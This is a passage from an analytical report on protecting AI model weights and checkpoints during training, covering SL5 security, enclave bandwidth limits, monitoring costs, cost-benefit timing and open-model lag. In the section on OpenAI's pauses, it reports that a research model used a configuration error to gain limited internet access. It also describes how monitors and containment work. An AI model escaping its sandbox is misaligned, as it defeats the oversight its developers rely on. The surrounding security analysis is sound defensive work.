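| The hypothetical training run used earlier | 90 days |
| The tests behind OpenAI's first warning about Astra | A few days |

The few days of tests on Astra gave OpenAI enough notice to restrict access and pause some work, but not enough to put up a building or redesign a chip.

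Even a company that has already built everything SL5 requires can't wait for a test during the run before activating it. If a 90-day run passes a dangerous threshold on day 30 and activation takes 182 days, the company must start activation 152 days before training begins. A company that has built nothing would have to stop the run for years, continue with weaker protection or give up the model.

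A safety buffer doesn't solve this problem. In the earlier example, a four-week upgrade raised the buffer from 5.5 to 7.5 times the model's effective compute. A 26-week activation would raise it to 18.5 times (5.5 + 0.5 × 26), or about 25 points on that example's test. The company would have to act at a score of 35 instead of 60. At that point, it could hardly know whether the model would ever become dangerous.

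The company therefore has to decide based on a forecast of the planned model's capabilities, because no test of a snapshot can come early enough. The draft defines "covered models" as frontier models that pass capability thresholds the company itself has designated as requiring SL5. Less capable models can run elsewhere on the secure network. Read literally, the definition excludes early snapshots until the model passes the threshold. Moving the files at that point would be easy, since a 14 TB checkpoint fits on a few disks, but the company would also need a secure cluster to continue the run. If it expects the finished model to be covered, it should start training at a site that can hold covered models.

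Nevo proposes small pilot sites that could serve as "emergency" facilities for models found after training to need strict protection. These sites could run a finished model but not pretrain one. They would protect a model from the day it arrived, but an attacker might already have copied it or one of its late snapshots during training.

Nevo also argues that building the option of SL5 doesn't in itself slow AI progress, because companies don't have to use it. This is a good reason to build it early, even if a company expects to apply it only rarely. But if activating SL5 takes longer than a run, the company still has to decide whether to use it before the run starts.

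### Isolated networks

The network in the SL5 draft has no connection to the outside world. Companies keep covered models in smaller isolated areas within it, called weight enclaves, and hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave. The limit is a last defence against someone who has got past all the others, because it makes copying the weights very slow:

time to copy the weights = file size / permitted rate

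If a company wants stealing the 2 TB of weights in a trillion-weight model to take a year, it can allow about 63 kilobytes of outbound data a second. At roughly 4 bytes per token, that is about 16,000 tokens of text a second for everyone outside the enclave. But 10,000 agents producing 50 tokens a second each would need 2 megabytes a second, more than thirty times the limit. At that rate, an attacker could copy out the weights in under 12 days. Storing the weights at 4 bits instead of 16 would cut that time by three quarters.

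Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact bandwidth limit to each company and suggest ways to work within it. A company could keep the model's reasoning inside the enclave and send out only its answers, or have a covered model write experiment plans for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out. These methods save bandwidth but restrict how staff can use their most capable model.

Each enclave must be in a single facility, and enclaves at different sites can't connect directly over a network. Transfers above the limit have to travel on encrypted disks. This could rule out training one model across several data centres, because ordinary training combines the gradients from all the chips at every step, which happened roughly 14,000 times a day in Olmo 3's pretraining. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, a form of reinforcement learning in which sites exchange gradients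 by disk once a day. A company that can't make this work would have to fit the whole run into one secure site or leave part of its computing power unused.

OpenAI has accepted a milder form of isolation than the one in the SL5 draft, which cuts off the entire network on which staff develop and use covered models. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that the company will no longer let frontier models reach the internet during training.

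### Slower access for researchers

Inside a weight enclave, researchers can't write and run code interactively. They must test each program and get it approved and signed before it enters. A researcher debugging a program that reads a model's internal signals might normally try ten small changes in an afternoon, but in an enclave each change could need its own review. This would also hinder safety research, because studying a model's internal workings requires direct access to the weights.

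A simple formula gives the effect on a project:

new duration / old duration = 1 + s(k − 1)

How much strict security rules delay a project depends on how much of the work needs direct access to the model's weights, and how much longer that work takes under the rules. Suppose it takes three times as long. If a fifth of the project needs the weights, the whole project takes 40 per cent longer; if only a twentieth does, it takes 10 per cent longer. These figures are invented, but they show why the rules would slow some teams more than others. A team that compares snapshots would have to work around the rules every day, but one that prepares training data might hardly notice them.

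Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the slowdown by allowing quick experiments on the wider secure network, outside the enclaves. AI models can run experiments there in confined environments without a full human review of their code. Bringing in outside material, such as a new public dataset, takes longer because all external data has to wait in a separate area for automatic screening, and people check what the screening flags.

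The arrangement also makes it more burdensome to protect every snapshot from the first day. Researchers who can use weak snapshots outside the enclave can continue much of their work at close to normal speed. They lose that option if the company treats every snapshot as a covered model, even though the earliest ones may be of little use to a thief.

### What OpenAI's pauses and monitoring cost

OpenAI described some drawbacks of stronger security in its account of 18 August 2026. Right after the break-in at Hugging Face, the company stopped running frontier models on research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each job before letting it resume.

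OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. During the pause, its staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended the monitoring. The company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on 18 August while researchers used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the safeguards. Many jobs involving Astra or hacking also had to wait until staff moved them to systems that met the new standard, with safety and alignment work moving first. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

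OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Its executives also didn't estimate how long the new procedures would delay the company, according to 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. They had moved many researchers and a lot of computing power to alignment and monitoring, so the pause probably cost less than leaving the same machines idle for two weeks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. OpenAI had resumed training by late October, according to the same article.

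The clearest figure in OpenAI's August account is for monitoring, which the company estimated uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored. Inference is the computing a model does to produce its output. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. False alarms can therefore cause delays, which the 20 per cent figure doesn't include.

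Monitoring that adds 20 per cent to the compute used for inference adds much less to a whole training run. Suppose inference takes 70 per cent of the compute in reinforcement learning. Monitoring all of it then adds 14 per cent to that stage. If reinforcement learning accounts for a quarter of all training compute, monitoring adds 3.5 per cent to the whole run. It adds almost nothing during pretraining, when the model isn't using tools or carrying out tasks, so requiring it from the first day would take little more compute than requiring it from the start of reinforcement learning.

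OpenAI's figures are only a partial guide to the cost of protecting weights from theft, because the company introduced these measures mainly to contain its models, monitor them and improve their alignment. Some of the measures also help prevent theft, such as isolating networks and removing access rights that staff and systems didn't need. Thiergart and colleagues also expect defences against a misaligned model to overlap substantially with those against a hostile state. But OpenAI's August account doesn't include the cost of shielded buildings or redesigned chips, so SL5 could cost far more.

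The case also differs from early protection because OpenAI was changing systems already in use. Some of the delay came from stopping jobs, examining them and moving them one by one. A company that built the same controls into its research systems from the start might avoid much of that disruption, though its researchers would have to work under the controls for longer.

### Ground lost to rivals

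A delay leaves machines idle and can also give a competitor time to catch up. Mowshowitz put the lead of Anthropic's Model 2 over Mythos at about a month, and a two-week delay would use up about half of a lead like that. The delay would matter less if the company had a longer lead or if its rivals paused too.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, didn't announce a similar pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic says its safeguards prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one. Both companies continued to develop models, though they limited or delayed some releases. All the frontier companies had signed a letter about "pacing" development, but a company that stops can still lose ground to one that continues.

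Two weeks is also a poor guide to how far SL5 would set a company back against its rivals. A company that moved its weights into an enclave would do research more slowly for as long as the rules applied. If its research took 10 per cent longer, after a year it would be about a month behind an otherwise equal rival. At 40 per cent longer, it would be more than three months behind. The gap would be smaller if the rival had to accept similar restrictions, or if the company did more of its work outside the enclave.

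A company can also lose its lead through weak security, because a rival that steals its weights catches up at once. But a company can easily underinvest in security even when stronger protection would be in its own interest, because it can count the days it loses to security but may never learn about a theft that security prevented.

### Doubts about SL5

Nevo gives two reasons to doubt that companies would adopt SL5 on their own. A company suffers only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its model. If a foreign state plants a hidden weakness for use in a war, for example, the company's peacetime profits don't change. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind competitors that don't. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) questions whether companies will slow down when that conflicts with their financial ambitions.

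OpenAI's pauses are some evidence against the strongest version of this doubt, since the company did stop valuable work. However, it did so after a serious incident and a warning about Astra, and resumed much of the work within weeks. Paying for years of construction before any model has been shown to need it would be much harder. The Task Force itself thinks that, without a change of course, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues list a company approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use for their draft, so if that forecast is right, the protection would arrive too late for that use.

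Other doubts concern whether the measures would work, a question that already divided RAND's experts in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues list several unsolved problems in their own plan:

- Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help, and laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely they can monitor employees.
- Nobody yet has a reliable way to detect data that a skilled attacker has altered to corrupt a model.
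- Long-distance links between sites may remain vulnerable to states even with two separate encryption devices in series.
- Chips with the necessary features may not be available in time.
- Companies would certify their own buildings, which may give less assurance than government approval.

*Data center security standards for AI*, a review by the American think tank Foundation for American Innovation, says that monitoring methods that work in ordinary company networks may not be able to handle the amount of data that moves through an AI cluster. It adds that the cost of lost computing time complicates the decision to shut systems down during an attack. It also finds that existing standards don't adequately cover access to checkpoint systems or the integrity of checkpoint files.

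These problems weaken the case for SL5 more than the case for its individual measures. A limit on outgoing data could stop a criminal group or an employee even if a foreign state eventually found a way around it. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be at about SL3 or below, so they could improve their protection considerably without reaching SL5. But a developer shouldn't accept the full burden of SL5 for every weak snapshot on the assumption that a state then couldn't steal it.

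### Early protection or a late upgrade

People who oppose strict early security point out that many runs turn out to be harmless, because they fail or produce models no more dangerous than those anyone can download. A developer that protected all these runs at the highest level would slow its research for little benefit. Supporters usually reply that adding security in the middle of a run costs more than starting with it, because the developer has to stop work and rebuild systems while its machines and staff wait.

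Both arguments can be right, depending on how likely the run is to need the protection and how long an upgrade would take. On cost alone, early protection is the better choice if

p × (cost of the pause + expected loss from theft before the upgrade) > cost of early protection

where p is the probability that the run will need strict security. Take the earlier hypothetical run that costs 100 units, and suppose each day of delay costs the developer half a unit. Early protection costs 10 units in slower research and other running costs. If a run that needs protection doesn't get it until the upgrade, there is a 5 per cent chance of a theft that costs 200 units, for an expected loss of 10. The table assumes that early protection would prevent this theft. All the figures are invented.

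| Time needed to upgrade mid-run | Cost of the pause | Early protection is cheaper if p exceeds (ignoring theft) | Early protection is cheaper if p exceeds (including theft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 7 | Never cheaper | 59 per cent |
| 4 weeks | 14 | 71 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 6 months | 91 | 11 per cent | 10 per cent |

Waiting is often reasonable if the developer can upgrade security in two weeks, but if the upgrade takes six months, early protection is worthwhile even for a run with a fairly small chance of becoming dangerous. A developer might therefore start a run in a secure building but wait to add an extra approval step. This calculation counts only the developer's own losses, so any harm that falls on the public instead would strengthen the case for acting early.

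Fixed costs are also less likely to be wasted than running costs. If a training run turns out to be harmless, the developer can still use the building, the chips and the vetted staff for the next one, but it can't recover the weeks that researchers spent waiting for permission to open a weak checkpoint.

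## Choosing a protection level for each checkpoint, and when to lower it

A developer can choose between four basic rules for protecting the checkpoints of a training run. It can give every checkpoint the highest security from the first step, set the level by what it expects the finished model to be able to do, raise the level as tests reveal new abilities, or wait until release. Real frameworks mix these rules, but their strengths and weaknesses are easier to see when each is considered separately.

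### Four rules

Giving every checkpoint the highest level of protection from the first training step works even if the developer knows nothing about the model, because a late test or a bad forecast can't leave a dangerous snapshot exposed. But researchers would work under the heaviest restrictions even with files weaker than models anyone can download. Some might take shortcuts, such as keeping a private copy outside the secure site, and one such copy would undo much of the benefit. Supporters of the rule can reply that researchers could do much of this work on smaller models, and that a developer with a secure site already built pays only running costs. That reply is strong for a run that starts from a strong existing model, or where stronger security takes longer to switch on than the run lasts, but weak for small experimental runs, of which a research team may do hundreds.

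A forecast lets a developer prepare in time without treating every run as dangerous. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers still behind the leading companies, relies heavily on forecasts. It requires security to be in place before the developer trains a model that reaches a dangerous threshold, but most safeguards against misuse can wait until deployment. Before each larger run, the developer uses test results and scaling laws to argue that the model won't pass a threshold the developer isn't ready for, and a third party must approve the argument. The template suggests roughly SL3 for a model that could help with chemical or biological weapons and SL5 for one that could automate AI research. It doesn't set a level for hacking until the developer has studied the likely damage.

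Forecasts of dangerous skills are often wrong, however, and they tend to be too low because developers keep improving their methods. A developer also has a financial reason to prefer a low forecast. But a forecast only has to be good enough to choose between a few security levels, and predicting that a model will surpass the company's last release is much easier than predicting its score. Forecasts are most reliable when the new run is a larger version of a familiar one, and least reliable when the developer is trying a new training method.

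Raising protection in response to tests spares a developer from applying strict security to a disappointing model. METR's template starts with inexpensive public tests and requires a full evaluation once a model passes any of the limits set for them. The developer repeats the full evaluation after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and at least every six months. But the results come late. The template limits the delay by halting frontier development if the developer can't confirm, within four weeks of starting the evaluation, that its security matches the model's abilities. Someone could still steal a checkpoint during those four weeks, and a halt wouldn't undo the theft. This risk matters little to a developer well behind the frontier, since an attacker can download a better model. It also matters less to a company that can strengthen its security within days. A frontier company that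 needs months to do so has to start before the test results arrive.

A developer that waits until release to strengthen protection will have its most complete test results and a model it has stopped changing. A launch also attracts attention and puts copies on more servers, so the risk of theft may well rise then. But stealing a finished model a week before launch does as much damage as stealing it a week after, and a model that never launches would never get the stronger protection. Even if few outsiders know an unreleased model exists, employees could still steal it, and outsiders can find out about it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on internal models, notes that in 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. Waiting makes sense only if the finished model will be no more dangerous than what anyone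 can already download, or if the developer has good reason to think it harmless and plans to publish the weights anyway.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Strict security costs $50 million a month and cuts the monthly chance of theft from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The theft of the finished model would cause a loss of $10 billion. If a checkpoint carries a share *v* of the finished model's value, strict security prevents an expected monthly loss of

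(0.01 − 0.001) × $10 billion × *v* = $90 million × *v*

This exceeds the $50 million cost once *v* is above 50/90, or about 56 per cent.

If development takes ten months from the first training step to release, and the model's value rises by 10 percentage points a month, it reaches that share after 5.6 months, and strict security becomes worthwhile. A real model's value would rise less evenly. If midtraining raised it from 40 to 60 per cent at the start of month five, strict security should be in place by then.

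Strict security may also take three months to prepare. The table shows how the dates change with the size of the loss.

| Loss if someone steals the finished model | Share of value at which strict security pays | When it should be in place | When preparation should begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | Never | Never | Never |
| $10 billion | 56 per cent | After 5.6 months | After 2.6 months |
| $20 billion | 28 per cent | After 2.8 months | One week before training |
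| $50 billion | 11 per cent | After 1.1 months | About two months before training |

Suppose the developer also has to wait a month after saving a snapshot to learn what the model can do. In the $10 billion case, it has to start preparing after 2.6 months, when its latest results describe the model as it was after 1.6 months. That snapshot has 16 per cent of the final value, and the developer has to act on those results to have protection in place by the time the model reaches 56 per cent. With a loss of $20 billion or more, preparation has to begin before there is any snapshot to test, so the developer has to rely on a forecast.

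A developer that waits until a test shows the break-even value will be four months late, because the result takes one month and the preparation takes three. The next table gives the extra cost of three policies before release, in millions of dollars, compared with starting on the best date.

| Loss if someone steals the finished model | Strict from the first step | Wait for a test | Wait for release |
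|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 275 | 0 | 0 |
| $10 billion | 139 | 72 | 89 |
| $20 billion | 69 | 144 | 469 |
| $50 billion | 28 | 360 | 1,778 |

If the loss is $10 billion, strict security from the first step is the most expensive policy, because the developer spends more than five months guarding snapshots that aren't worth the expense. If the loss is $20 billion, it is the cheapest of the three, and at $50 billion the others cost many times as much. A developer that expects its next model to be much more dangerous than its last can't assume the same policy will still be right.

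A forecast can improve on all three if the developer uses it to choose a start date. With a loss of $10 billion, starting *m* months too early or too late costs $4.5 million × *m*². A one-month error costs $4.5 million and a three-month error about $40 million, compared with $72 million for waiting for a test. Using the forecast therefore costs less than waiting if its date is less than four months off. If the developer uses the forecast only to choose a level and applies that level from the first day, a dangerous run costs the same as under the strictest rule, but a harmless one avoids the expense.

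### Where the calculation can mislead

The example treats a disaster as a large financial loss. Suppose one theft in a thousand led to a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. That would add $10 billion to the expected loss and halve the break-even share to 28 per cent. At one theft in a hundred, the share would be about 5 per cent. Nobody can measure which probability is closer to the truth, yet a developer would start in the third month under the first and in the first weeks under the second. It is also hard to accept that a small saving on many runs makes up for thousands of deaths in one. Dangerous ability also needn't grow along with commercial value. A snapshot worth 30 per cent of the finished model to a competitor might still give someone all the help they need to build a weapon.

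The assumed chance of theft is probably too low if companies estimate it from the thefts they know about. If they notice only one theft in four, a rate that looks like 1 per cent a month is actually 4 per cent. Strict security that still prevents nine out of ten thefts would then be worth its cost once a checkpoint reaches 14 per cent of the final value. An unnoticed theft can also do more harm, because nobody warns the people the thief might attack.

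Attackers also respond to what the developer does. If stronger protection for the files leads them to bribe employees instead, the monthly chance of theft might fall only to 0.5 per cent. Strict security would then prevent an expected loss of $50 million a month for the finished model and less for every earlier snapshot, so it would never be worth its cost before release. Timing matters too, because an attacker who knows that strict protection starts in the sixth month can strike in the fifth, and one who is already inside the network may still be there when it starts. The developer therefore has reason to look for intruders before changing controls and not to announce the date of the change. For the same reasons, it can't base the choice on a single probability of theft.

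The example's last weakness is that the company doing the calculation may suffer only part of the loss. If $4 billion of the $10 billion falls on the developer and $6 billion on everyone else, the developer's own benefit is at most $36 million a month. It would never choose strict security, although the public would want it once a checkpoint reached 56 per cent of the final value. RAND makes the same point about judgement, since one security team's unusual view can affect many people outside the company. Another RAND report, on how the US government might promote stronger security at AI companies, says that competitive pressure casts doubt on self-regulation but that excessive requirements could limit innovation. A regulator could help by making developers count the public's share of the loss, without choosing the security level of every file.

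### Six files

The table compares the rules by applying them to particular files, for a developer that expects its finished model to need strict protection. "Basic" means ordinary protection, including a register of copies and checks that nobody has altered them.

| File | Highest from the first step | Forecast for the finished model | Test results | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | Strict | Strict | Basic | Basic |
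| Late snapshot | Strict | Strict | Strict, if the results arrive in time | Basic |
| Base model | Strict | Strict | Strict, if testers briefly post-train it | Basic |
| Helpful-only version | Strict | Strict | Strict | Basic until release |
| Finished model used only internally | Strict | Strict | Strict | Basic permanently |
| Old snapshot of a superseded model | Strict | Strict | Basic once an open model matches it | Strict |

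Here, the release rule oddly gives an old snapshot of a model released long ago more protection than the company's most advanced unreleased model.

Basic protection is usually enough for an early snapshot, because most attackers can download a better model. But if a run starts from an existing strong model, its first snapshot may be nearly as capable as that model, so whether a snapshot counts as early should depend on its capabilities rather than on when it was saved.

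A late checkpoint should have the same protection as the finished model, because it can be worth nearly as much to a thief. A developer that wants a lower protection level should have to show that the checkpoint would still be far from dangerous after a modest amount of further training.

The base model also needs strict protection, even though its raw scores on realistic tasks can be close to zero. A developer that relied on those scores would weaken protection just when the most expensive part of training is complete. Until someone has post-trained and tested a copy, the developer should assume that the base model is as dangerous as the finished version is forecast to be.

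A helpful-only version needs about the same protection against theft as the released model, but far fewer people should be able to use it, and they should normally do so through the developer's monitored systems.

The finished model used only inside the company may be the most valuable of the six. It can be ahead of everything on sale, and its secrets will usually last longest. A company may have good reasons not to release it, such as the cost of running it for customers, but its weights are no less useful to a thief. If the company keeps only one file under its strictest controls, that file should probably be this model's weights.

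An old checkpoint can have lighter protection once other developers' openly downloadable models are as capable as it is. How soon that happens depends on how fast those models improve.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Most estimates from 2026 put the leading open models between three and eight months behind the best closed ones. The estimates differ mainly because they measure different abilities.

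*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in general ability by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each major open model's score on a broad index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because Kimi was still the best open model. Several other open models were 71 to 175 days behind at launch.

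The *Open-weight models* page from the research group Epoch AI lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI put the gap at four months for the period since January 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields and estimated a longer gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

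Open models tend to be further behind at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 but had narrowed to 4 to 7 months in July 2026. The 4-month figure came from tests of particular skills, and the 7-month figure from simulated networks in which the model had to carry out a whole attack. AISI treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a gap of 6 to 7 months on Epoch AI's hacking index, but warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then found that an open model from November matched a closed one from June on three new simulated networks, though neither completed AISI's hardest network.

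| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average | About 3 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Fitted trend | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
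| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

An open model that matches a closed one in general ability may still lag behind it in a dangerous skill. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was only 95 days behind on Raschka's measure. But when UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested it on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, it turned none of them into an attack that could run any program the attacker chose. The best closed models did this for 20 of the flaws on average. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best closed models. If a developer had lowered protection for an old model because Kimi K3 matched that model's general score, it might have exposed a hacking skill that no open model yet had.

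A developer's description of its open model isn't enough to establish that it matches an old checkpoint, either. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open model to match Mythos 5 at hacking in AISI's tests. The only reliable way to establish a match is to test the open model and the old checkpoint on the same dangerous tasks, with similar post-training and tools for both.

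### How long a secret stays worth keeping

These gaps run from the day a closed model became public to the day an open one matched it. A checkpoint exists before its model goes on sale, so its secret can last longer than the gap:

time left = head start + gap

The head start is the time between today and the first release of an equally capable closed model. It is negative if such a model has already been released. The checkpoints in the table are hypothetical, and the table uses a gap of three months for general ability and seven months for hacking.

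| Checkpoint | Head start | Time left with a 3-month gap | Time left with a 7-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches a closed model released 6 months ago | −6 months | None | 1 month |
| Matches a closed model released 2 months ago | −2 months | 1 month | 5 months |
| Finished model, 2 months before release | 2 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| Internal model, 4 months ahead of any release | 4 months | 7 months | 11 months |

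On these figures, a secret about a frontier model is worth keeping for months, or perhaps a year, but not for decades. That weakens the case for spending tens of billions of dollars on permanent secrecy for any one model, but not the case for a secure building, which can protect each new model in turn. A few months can also be valuable. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before everyone has similar tools.

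Claude Mythos Preview illustrates this. Anthropic restricted it to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic. About five months after Mythos Preview was announced, Zhipu AI's open model GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. An attacker who could download GLM-5.3 had much less reason to steal even a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart still score Mythos Preview slightly higher on the hacking index, at 165 compared with 160 for GLM-5.3.

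The gap on launch day can also understate how long secrets last, because an ability just beyond the newest open model won't be openly available until the next open release, which may be months away. The next gap may also differ from past ones. AISI said in July that its results couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps in hacking skill that closed models had made that spring. A developer should therefore use the average gap to plan a review, and lower protection only after an open model has caught up.

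In the worked example, strict security may start to cost more than it saves even before that. Suppose the finished model's secret value falls in a straight line from 100 per cent to zero over the seven months after release. With a loss of $10 billion, strict security costs more than it saves once the value drops below 56 per cent, a little over three months in. With a loss of $50 billion, that point comes a little over six months in.

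Some reasons to protect a checkpoint remain after an open model catches up with it. An attacker can use a stolen copy of an old model to look for ways around the refusals of the version customers are still using, or of a successor built from it. A series of old snapshots can reveal training methods, and any snapshot the developer might load again needs protection from tampering. The EU's exemption for surpassed models doesn't distinguish between these reasons, but a developer can, for example by letting more researchers open an old file while still checking its fingerprint every time someone loads it.

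The main drawback of strict protection is that it restricts access to files people need. This matters little for an encrypted archive that nobody opens, so a developer has no strong reason to lower protection for an old snapshot until a researcher asks to use it.

### Deleting, keeping and publishing old checkpoints

Deleting a checkpoint that nobody needs is the cheapest way to protect it. Each full checkpoint of the hypothetical trillion-weight model takes up 14 TB. If the training run lasts as long as Olmo 3's 656,000 steps and the developer saves every 500, the run will produce about 1,300 checkpoints, or 18,000 TB. Keeping one in fifty leaves 26. If nobody will resume training from those, the developer can also discard the optimizer state and keep only the weights, which total 52 TB. The developer then has far fewer files to guard, and they are less convenient for a thief who wants to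 continue the run.

Deletion only works if it reaches every copy, so a register of copies is useful here too. If each checkpoint has its own encryption key, the developer can also destroy that key. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, but it doesn't affect copies that someone has already decrypted.

A developer can also delete too much. It needs some trusted old copies in case someone has corrupted the training data. If a released model is found to deceive its users, staff can test a series of old snapshots to learn when the behaviour began and which change in training might have caused it. A developer might sensibly keep the last snapshot before each change of data or training method, a few at regular intervals, and every version that staff or outside testers used. After a serious incident, investigators may need the model itself. OpenAI encrypted its research model after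 the Hugging Face break-in, which preserved that evidence without leaving the model available to run.

Old checkpoints are also valuable to researchers outside the company, who have had to rely mostly on checkpoints of models far from the frontier, such as Pythia and Olmo. Checkpoints from a frontier run could show whether a skill such as hacking grows gradually or appears between two tests, which would help every developer choose its trigger points. The developer can let selected researchers run tests on its own systems and publish the scores without publishing the files.

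Some developers, including EleutherAI and Ai2, have published their snapshots. This helps research and lets people with little compute start from the middle of a run and try a different ending, without repeating the earlier training. Some organisations want independence more than research. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code, and suggests that such projects aim to own a model they couldn't have rented from anyone. AISI adds that an open model can run privately, and that its provider can't change or withdraw it later.

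Most open releases are less complete. Mozilla examined sixteen notable ones and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A company may be willing to let others use its finished model but not learn how it was made, which a series of checkpoints would partly reveal.

If the finished weights are already public, publishing earlier snapshots usually adds little danger. RAND notes that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it has no value. That doesn't automatically apply to the model's other checkpoints, which may still contain dangerous knowledge that the developer removed before release. The developer should therefore test each snapshot separately. For a closed model, publishing a checkpoint requires much stronger evidence than relaxing its security does. A developer that relaxes its controls too early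 can tighten them again and may have lost nothing, but it can't take back a file that thousands of people have downloaded.
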